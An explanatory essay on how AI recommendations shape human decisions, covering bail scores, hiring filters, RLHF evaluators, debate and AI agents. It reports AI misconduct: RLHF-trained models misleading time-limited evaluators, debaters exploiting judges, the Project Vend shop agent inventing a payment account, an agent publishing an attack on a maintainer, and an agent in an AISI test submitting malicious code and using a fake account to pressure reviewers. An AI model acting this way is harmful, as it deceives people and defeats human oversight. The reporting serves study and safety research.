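At a person's first court hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Further rules turn these scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests in which chance determined whether the judge saw the scores and the recommendation.

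The researchers could compute the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it. That makes it possible to compare the judge's decisions in similar cases:

| Formula's recommendation | Judge set bail, recommendation withheld | Judge set bail, recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
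| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%. The overall share of people who had to post bail doesn't reveal this influence. It hardly changed, because the judge became harsher when the formula recommended bail and more lenient when it did not.

### Whether the judge's decisions got better

A decision can move towards the recommendation without improving. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone on a bond who then misbehaves, or sets bail for someone who would have behaved on a bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of error, because it depends on what a person who had to post bail would have done without it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem in lending. A lender finds out whether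 the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

Random assignment makes the two sets of decisions comparable anyway. Suppose the judge decides 100 cases without the score and 100 with it. Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same number of people who would behave if released on a bond, although nobody knows that number.

| | Released and behaved | Released and misbehaved |
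|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 58 | 12 |
| With the score | 60 | 10 |

With the score, the judge released two more people who behaved. Both groups had the same number of such people, so two fewer faced needless bail. Wrong releases also fell by two, so the score prevented four errors per 100 cases. If the judge had released different people but the totals had stayed at 58 and 12, the score would have influenced the decisions without improving them.

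In the actual trial, showing the judge the recommendation had no statistically significant effect on the judge's error rate, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The method assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. That would be false if, for example, the judge told someone their score and it frightened them into behaving.

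The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, so it is harder to estimate how the formula would have performed by itself. When the formula recommended a bond but the judge set bail, we don't know how the person would have behaved on a bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated a range by assuming first that all of these people would have behaved, then that none would. Even with this uncertainty, the formula alone would have set needless bail more often than the judge did, especially for non-white people. Llama 3, an older open language model from Meta, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same inputs as the formula. A newer model might use those inputs better, but it would still lack whatever else the judge learned in court.

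The comparison between the judge alone and the formula depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted. For violent crime, the judge alone did better when a needless bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a wrong release. For missed court dates, it had to count at least 1.63 times as much. The formula was not clearly better at any weighting tested.

These results come from one county and about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. Their definition of a correct decision also ignores whether bail would have prevented a crime, so setting bail counts as correct even for someone who would have committed one either way. But other evidence points in a similar direction. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial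 and sentencing decisions.

The judge's decisions changed far less than those of the participants in the hiring experiment. The judge had professional experience, information that the formula lacked, and real people to answer for, while the participants had four minutes and candidates of similar quality. Because the experiments differed in all these ways, we can't tell which difference mattered most, but a recommendation probably has more influence when a person has little other reason to prefer one option.

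One possible safeguard is to have people decide before they see the advice. In two experiments on a legal task, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that people who gave their verdict before receiving incorrect AI support judged more accurately than those who received it first. When the AI was right, seeing the advice first seemed to help in one experiment but made no significant difference in the larger one. Deciding first may therefore do little harm when the advice is good, although people who have already committed to a verdict might resist a useful correction.

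### How an accurate prediction can lead to a worse decision

A prediction can do harm even without over-reliance. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) models a perfectly rational doctor who sees a forecast of how long a cancer patient will live. The forecast is based on past patients' records and does not account for the treatment the new patient will get. If the forecast is two months, the doctor needs to know how the earlier patients were treated. A heavy dose may still help if they had minimal treatment, but it would probably only add to the patient's suffering if they had the heaviest treatment available.

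The model has two steps. The doctor first uses the forecast to update her beliefs about past patients and about how well the treatment works. She then uses the updated beliefs to choose a dose. In the paper's main simulation, a patient's average survival in months is

12 − (0.1 × weight) + (effect × dose)

where "effect" is the number of extra months per unit of dose. For a patient who weighs 80 kg, this is 4 + (effect × dose). The true effect is 1, and past patients of this weight received 12 units on average, so an accurate forecast is 16 months. The doctor chooses between 10 and 20 units, and gives the larger dose only if she expects it to add more than five months.

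The table works through three doctors. To keep the arithmetic simple, each is certain about the past dose, and the mistaken beliefs are invented.

| Initial beliefs | Dose without the forecast | Effect inferred from the forecast | Dose with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect 1, past dose 12 (both correct) | 20 | 12 ÷ 12 = 1 | 20 |
| Effect 1, past dose 30 (wrong) | 20 | 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4 | 10 |
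| Effect 0.4 (wrong), past dose 12 | 10 | 12 ÷ 12 = 1 | 20 |

The doctor in the second row correctly believes the treatment works well. She also thinks past patients had very large doses, so she takes a forecast of only 16 months to mean that the treatment is weaker than she thought. She halves the dose, which cuts her patient's average survival from 24 months to 14. She would have done better without the forecast, although it was accurate and her reasoning was sound. The doctor in the third row starts out too pessimistic about the treatment, and the same forecast corrects her estimate.

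In the simulations, the doctor is uncertain about several things at once. A wrong belief about past treatment could make outcomes worse than with no forecast, but a wrong belief about the effect was corrected if the doctor's other beliefs were right. Making the doctor more rational would not solve the problem. Similarly, rationality did not protect Chandra and colleagues' ideal reasoner, who wrongly assumed that a flattering chatbot was impartial.

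The same mistake could happen in court. Suppose a risk score is low because earlier defendants with similar records usually had to post bail, which gave them a reason to turn up. A judge who assumes those defendants were released without conditions may release the next defendant too readily.

Nyberg and colleagues recommend giving users full documentation and training. They also suggest asking prospective users what they believe about the training data, simulating the decisions that would follow, and correcting the beliefs that cause harm. The evidence so far comes entirely from simulations with simple linear relationships and a single forecast. It shows that the problem is possible, but not how often real doctors or judges face it.

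### The 190 applications the manager never sees

A recommendation usually leaves the other options in view, but a filter removes them. Suppose a hospital advertises a nursing post and receives 200 applications. Software passes ten to the ward manager, who reads them carefully and hires the person she likes best. Her choice is real, because she is free to hire any of the ten. But the software has already rejected the other 190 applicants, and she can't object to those decisions because she doesn't see the applications.

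How much the shortlist affected her decision depends on how closely the software's ranking matches hers. If the software chose the ten at random, there was only a 5% chance that they included the person she would have hired from the full 200. If it always selected the ten she would have liked best, it saved her time without changing her decision. She cannot judge the effect from her satisfaction with the new nurse, because she knows nothing about the applicants the software left out.

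A filter can also make hiring discriminatory when the manager is unbiased. Suppose half of the applicants trained abroad and are as good as the rest, but only one of them is among the ten people on the shortlist. A manager who ignores where people trained will then hire someone who trained abroad one time in ten instead of one time in two. An audit that looked only at her choices from the shortlist would not detect the discrimination.

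Without the software, though, a manager may still not read every application. Reading 200 applications at two minutes each takes almost seven hours, so a busy manager might read the first 30 and stop, which would exclude the other 170 people because they applied later. The hospital would have to compare the two shortlists to find out whether the software does better.

It could also add a few randomly chosen rejected applicants to each shortlist without marking them. If managers hired these applicants as often as they hired the software's choices, the software's ranking would have little to do with what managers wanted. If managers almost never hired them, the filter would probably be removing few people they wanted. This tests whether the software agrees with managers, who may be wrong about who would make a good nurse.

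### Decisive coalitions and agenda control

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, call this kind of filtering agenda control. Their report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive for a choice if its members can settle it whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power by losing any one member.

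On a three-member hiring panel that decides by majority, any two members who agree can decide an appointment. If an AI system takes one seat, only one of the three possible pairs is entirely human. If AI systems take two seats, no pair is entirely human, and the two systems can decide every appointment by agreeing with each other.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They identify three ways people can lose power: organisations can remove them from decisions, give AI systems a vote, or let AI systems determine which options reach the people who vote.

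The ward manager's case shows how an organisation that counts only formal votes can miss the last of these. She was the only person with a vote before the hospital bought the software, and she still is. She can choose between any two of the ten shortlisted applicants on her own, but she can't give the job to any of the other 190 unless the software shortlists them. For those applicants, the smallest decisive coalition is the manager and the software together.

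In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would fit that description too, so it matters who is in the coalition. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover power from AI systems. The systems would have to agree to hand it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems from many organisations would be expensive. The model can be used to describe such a process precisely, but it is not evidence that the process is under way.

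Boudreaux suggests monitoring how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks each system handles. Override rates would be of little use in the ward manager's case, because the manager has nothing to override if all ten applications are good. A high override rate can also be falsely reassuring, because the overrides may not be correct. The Wisconsin judge went against the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear evidence that seeing it helped the judge override it correctly.

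### Where human judgement alone is worse

The case for using these systems is strongest where people decide badly without them. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 American field experiment in which résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A tool without that bias could help reduce it. In Wilson and colleagues' own experiment, recommendations that favoured non-White candidates influenced people about as much as those that favoured White candidates. But the participants showed no significant racial preference without advice, so the experiment could not test whether neutral recommendations would correct a recruiter's prejudice.

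Emergency department staff must quickly decide which patients need help first. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, a research review, reports that AI models consistently outperform traditional protocols at identifying high-risk patients. If a model identifies a dangerous case that a nurse would have missed, relying on it may save the patient. However, most of the studies each covered only one institution, so a hospital can't assume that a model will work as well on its own patients.

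When software is more accurate than the person using it, giving that person the final say can add errors. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* describes earlier studies in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. None found that people with AI help were more accurate than the AI alone.

Suppose software gets 90 of 100 such judgements right, and a person overrules it 15 times. If five of those changes correct a mistake and ten introduce one, the combined score falls to 85. When there are only two possible answers, overruling the software improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of those cases. Researchers can check this for photographs because they know whose faces are shown, but employers usually can't because they never find out how the people they rejected would have done the job.

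## Human evaluators judging AI answers

Developers pay people to judge a model's answers and then train the model on those judgements. A manager who follows a bad recommendation makes one bad appointment, but an evaluator who approves a bad answer also helps to teach the model to give more like it. The process is a loop:

answer → evaluator's judgement → training → later answers → next judgement

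An evaluator with three minutes to judge a chatbot's reply to the nurse with the job offer can see whether it is clear, friendly and complete, but can't call the hospital to check its claims about staff turnover. If the evaluator approves replies with a reassuring turnover figure more often than replies that admit the figure is unknown, training will make such figures more common, including invented ones. The next evaluator will then see more claims they don't have time to check.

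*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the RLHF training loop using three scores: whether the answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and an automatic score that imitates human approval, usually produced by a reward model. Training directly raises only the automatic score. Approval tends to rise with it, since the automatic score reproduces people's weaknesses as judges as well as their strengths. Correctness rises only to the extent that the automatic score is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

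### How training favours the errors that evaluators miss

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 40% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a subtle one. Evaluators approve every correct answer, none of the answers with obvious errors and 80% of those with subtle errors. We can treat these approval rates as scores (r) of 1, 0 and 0.8 in the idealised formula from the discussion of sycophancy, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr). If β is 2, a round of training multiplies the share of correct answers by about 7.4, of subtle errors by about 5 and of obvious errors by 1. We then rescale the shares so they add up to 100%.

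| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 80% | 91% |
| Obvious errors | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| Subtle errors | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Share of wrong answers that evaluators approve | 16% | 44% | 69% |

Training makes this model much better, but it removes almost all of the obvious errors and few of the subtle ones, so most of the remaining errors are the kind that evaluators miss. By the end of training, evaluators approve 69% of wrong answers, although they are no less skilled than before. A developer who relied on their approval would think the model was right 97% of the time.

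On harder questions, evaluators may not be able to tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and evaluators approve 80% of confident answers and 40% of hedged ones, whether or not they are right. Two rounds of the same training raise the share of confident answers from 20% to 55%. Approval rises from 48% to 62%, while correctness stays at 50%. If confident answers were wrong more often than hedged ones, correctness would fall.

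### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues found something close to this second pattern in two tasks. In one, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments). In the other task, a small coding model wrote Python programs. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked and could run it on their own tests.

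The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten computing and engineering students judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

The researchers trained the reading model separately with each of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they did not have enough human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests for each program.

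| Task and training score | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from the model correcting its easier mistakes.

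The evaluators did not put in less effort with the trained models. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained coding model's programs. After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass all of an evaluator's simple tests. When the researchers trained models on correctness itself, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed score, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

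The researchers also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model trained to write them, but the detector did little better than chance on the programs in this experiment.

### Whether the training was realistic

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the effect may have come from errors in the set-up. They found that the training code cut each passage off after 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. When neither the model nor the system scoring it can find the answer, the model can learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training,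 the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains much of the original model's failure to improve. However, the original pattern of the automatic score rising while accuracy fell did not recur, even without the full passages, so it may also have depended on the older model or its way of answering.

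The original paper's lead author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model was not given the passage because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in finding the right answer. Their objections to the programming task are weaker because they did not rerun it with its faults corrected. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

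The reruns by Chandna and colleagues also had no human evaluators. The original results still show that people with only a few minutes to judge approved many more wrong answers from models trained in this way, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary training has the same effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding models for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' approval. The disagreement is about how often paid evaluators, and the reward models that imitate them, lack the information to reward correct answers.

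### Advisers who keep being wrong

Evaluators who see many answers from the same model might learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each.

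In the first four discussions, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the correct answer, a "mixed" adviser did so half the time and an "unhelpful" adviser never did. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer. Participants with feedback learned the correct answer after each discussion. The table shows how often, across four experiments, participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth discussion.

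| Participant's view on the fifth question | Adviser | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure and correct | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Sure and correct | One-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Sure and correct | One-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
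| Sure, correct half the time | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Sure, correct half the time | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, four consecutive wrong answers had no measurable effect on whether people followed the AI. The 10-point difference in the fourth row could easily be due to chance. The first two rows come from separate experiments. The next four come from a single experiment that assigned feedback at random and confirmed the pattern.

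People did notice some of the AI's mistakes. In the conversations without feedback in that experiment, people accepted the AI's answer in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical of it in the fifth discussion. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

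Feedback helped only partly. In the first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful AI's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its answer on the final question. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because participants were least sure about these questions. Participants also could not tell whether the AI was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them, and thought both about equally likely.

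The AI was more persuasive than human advisers even before either had a track record. In the first discussion of the last experiment, it won 83% of disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers. Good results did little to raise this initial trust, but bad results reduced it. A helpful record made a clear difference for the AI but not for the human advisers, perhaps because they often explained even the correct answers badly.

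These participants earned nothing extra for being right, and those in the first three experiments were students. Professional evaluators would probably take more care, but they may also lack quick feedback, especially when they judge answers that are hard to check.

### Why a more persuasive adviser can make people less accurate

An adviser's effect on accuracy depends on the difference between how often it persuades people when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose it always disagrees with the person and is right half the time. If it succeeds with a share T of its true claims and a share F of its false ones, the person's accuracy afterwards is

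50% + (T − F) ÷ 2

In the final discussions of the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI persuaded people of 78% of true claims and 63% of false ones, giving them an accuracy of 57.5%. Human advisers persuaded people of 65% of true claims and 33% of false ones, for an accuracy of 66%. People were therefore right more often with the less persuasive advisers. The sample was too small to show that the gap between persuasion rates for true and false claims was wider for human advisers, but these figures show why persuasiveness alone is a poor measure of an adviser's usefulness.

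Across the four experiments, the AI's advantage when arguing for the truth grew with people's confidence in their initial answers. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the advantage at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% sure and about 17 points for people who were 90% sure. It came mainly from people who were confident and correct, because they were harder to talk out of their answers. Evaluators may therefore be least protected against false arguments on the subjects where they most need help.

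The written explanations that Marusich and colleagues tested did not widen the gap between T and F, though an explanation could in principle do so by showing the evaluator where a prediction goes wrong. The explanations were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive, and the neutral ones most clearly increased people's acceptance of the AI's predictions. The extremely persuasive ones had less effect on acceptance, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, and they slowed people's decisions. About 23% of people who saw either kind of persuasive explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation or none, but this difference could be due to chance.

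Showing those participants the correct answer after every case did not solve the problem. People can learn from feedback how reliable a model is overall, but not which of its next predictions will be wrong. This AI was right about 70% of the time, so some trust in it was reasonable, but a fluent explanation may persuade people to trust it in the cases where it is wrong.

### Two models arguing before a judge

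Recent models can persuade people more effectively than champion debaters can, so an evaluator who hears from only one model is at a disadvantage. In debate, a safety method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. When debate is used for training, the winner is rewarded. The hope is that a model defending a false answer will usually lose because its opponent can expose the flaw, so models will learn to argue for what is true.

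Suppose a judge has to decide whether a nurse must repay £3,000 of training costs if she resigns before June. Her contract is 60 pages long. If a single AI adviser says she owes nothing, the judge has to read all 60 pages to check. In a debate, a second AI can quote the repayment clause and give its page number. The judge then has to read only a few lines to confirm that the clause exists, however persuasive the first AI is.

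The better argument should win when the dispute depends on something the judge can check. Some falsehoods are also hard to defend consistently. One question used by Jones and colleagues describes a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day until day 10, and asks when it was half its final size. The correct answer is day 9. When the researchers told their AI adviser to argue for day 5, it abandoned that position in 54% of conversations.

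The better argument may lose if the judge can't assess the decisive point. For example, both models might quote the same clause but disagree about whether a court would enforce it. A judge who doesn't know the law may choose whichever model sounds more authoritative. The honest model may also know that an argument is false but be unable to find the faulty step because there are so many. If both models share a mistaken belief, neither will correct it. Debate also depends on the models relying on argument, and offers no obvious defence against a system that threatens the person in charge.

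### Early tests of debate

The early results on debate depended heavily on what the debaters knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews these results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about long passages. In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters could see a passage that the judge could not, and debate worked better than a single adviser.

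Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the source text from the judge. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. According to Jones and colleagues, the same research found that when a single model advised the judge, the truth had less of an advantage if the model was better at arguing. This fits the purpose of debate, because a persuasive model on its own can make either answer sound right, but two can use that skill to expose each other's errors.

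When the passage is hidden from the judge, debaters have evidence that the judge lacks, which may explain much of the benefit of debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without this difference in information, judges who heard a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered directly. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at identifying the right answer.

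### Newer results with human judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges but without a hidden passage. Their 507 participants considered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief that was likely to mislead them about specifics, an approach that Rahman and colleagues used in 2025. For example, people who believe that supersonic airliners never existed are likely to think that American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

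Judges chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the statements.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is unlikely to be chance. With a single adviser, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is encouraging because the judges had to rely on argument and the debaters had no secret text to quote. But the percentages imply that only about 90 people judged the debates, and that 15 more of them were right afterwards than before. The debate group also started out less accurate than the single-adviser group, and 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The final difference between the two groups, about 9 points, could also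 be chance. The experiment is better evidence that debate corrected some mistaken first impressions than that it made people reliable judges.

Judges' confidence gave some indication of when to trust them. In the larger pool of people who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Combining their judgements also helped. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

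Replacing the human judges with AI models gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after reading the debates, rising from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A better argument can also lose when AI judges discuss their answers. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so agreement among seven of them may be little better evidence than the answer of one.

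### Training models through debate

Most of these experiments used debate to help a judge with answers from already trained models. Using debate during training is a harder test because the debaters have many chances to discover what the judge gets wrong. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI judge and improved accuracy in mathematics, but Carro and colleagues report that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

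*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports better results from debate than from ordinary training on feedback from an AI judge. Accuracy eventually collapsed under ordinary training as the model learned to exploit the judge. With debate, it reached a higher peak and stayed high for many more steps, apparently because each debater's opponent could challenge its false claims. It still levelled off below the accuracy achieved by training directly on correct answers.

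Staying accurate matters most on questions without known answers, because a developer can't see when a model starts to exploit its judge and so can't stop training in time. But the researchers could measure the effect only because their questions had known answers, and they don't yet know whether it carries over to questions without them. The judge was also an AI model, and human judges may have different weaknesses for debaters to exploit.

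## Bargaining and pressure between people and AI agents

People increasingly bargain with AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as email and web browsers. The two sides have opposing interests, as a shopkeeper and a customer do when they haggle over a price, and either may press the other to give way. In an evaluation, by contrast, the evaluator and the developer both benefit, at least in principle, when the evaluator recognises the right answer.

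### The office shop

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was at first a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

The customers were Anthropic employees, and many tried to make Claudius misbehave. They persuaded it to issue discount codes and to apply them to prices it had already quoted to other people. It also gave away some items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others did the same, Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. That purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

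One employee argued for the shop's interests instead, asking why Claudius gave staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop using discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It also failed to take up a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, promising only to keep the request in mind.

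Claudius had less success getting people to do things for it. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge when it emailed them, but that was their role in the experiment. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

### Procedures and an AI manager

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and instructed it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added a manager agent called Seymour Cash. The number of discounts fell by about 80% after the manager was added, the number of free items halved, and weeks with losses became rare.

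The manager was more lenient than these figures suggest. It rejected over 100 of Claudius's requests to give customers easier terms but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each cost the shop an item's full price, whereas a discount usually costs only part of it. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. They sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", an example of the mutual reinforcement seen in delusional conversations.

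Anthropic credits the required procedures more than the manager. That is plausible, but the company changed several things at once and had no unchanged shop for comparison. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals.

An engineer tested an AI agent that managed a shop by proposing that they fix the price of onions for January. The manager drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would have owed the engineer $60 if the price had risen to $0.80, and the engineer would have owed the shop $60 if it had fallen to $0.50. The manager and a second AI agent were ready to proceed until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

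In a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius without evidence that a whole department had backed one candidate. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member named Mihir was the new chief executive, and the people running the project had to overrule it. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. It withdrew the offer after a colleague said Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

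### A rejected contribution and a public attack

The shop's customers were mostly playing and could walk away, but maintainers of open-source software have to answer strangers as part of the job. Anyone may inspect the software and propose changes. The maintainers decide which changes to accept, and a bad decision can affect everyone who uses the program.

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had written up this task so that beginners could learn from it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

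Shambaugh did not change his mind, which fits the DESPITE pattern from the nurse example. The maintainers later concluded that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including, so they would have rejected it from a human too.

The post had more success with other people. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. The estimate is informal, but it suggests that the attack damaged his reputation even though it didn't change his decision. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and later withdrew the article.

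It is unclear how far the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh considers two possibilities. Someone may have told it to write the attack or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it, or the behaviour may have developed from the file that describes the agent's personality, which the agent can edit in OpenClaw, the software it ran on. When Schneier shared Shambaugh's summary in *Malicious AI* (2026), a reader objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

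The operator then came forward anonymously. According to a later post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had switched between several companies' models so that no company could see everything it did. They did not explain why they left it running for six days after the attack. The operator has an obvious reason to play down their part, so this account doesn't settle the question.

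Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether an operator ordered an attack or the agent acted on its own, because one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people either way. That is true for the targets, but the difference matters for prevention, because punishing operators who order attacks would not stop an agent that attacks without an order.

### Invented supporters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a more elaborate attempt in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge with internet access and with the model developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions directed at real people or organisations. The figures imply that this happened in 1 of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5.

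In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed the problem and posted a warning. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent used its original account to deny the accusation, then used a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to agree that the code was harmless and press the project's maintainer to accept it.

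Demir told Reuters that these replies made him wonder whether he had accused someone wrongly. The invented engineer had made him appear outnumbered. Checking his suspicions with Claude, another Anthropic model, helped him stand by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

AISI says nobody instructed the agent to deceive people or forbade it from doing so. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve by permitted means, which may have encouraged agents to break the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not know when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world. Anthropic plans to study the transcripts itself.

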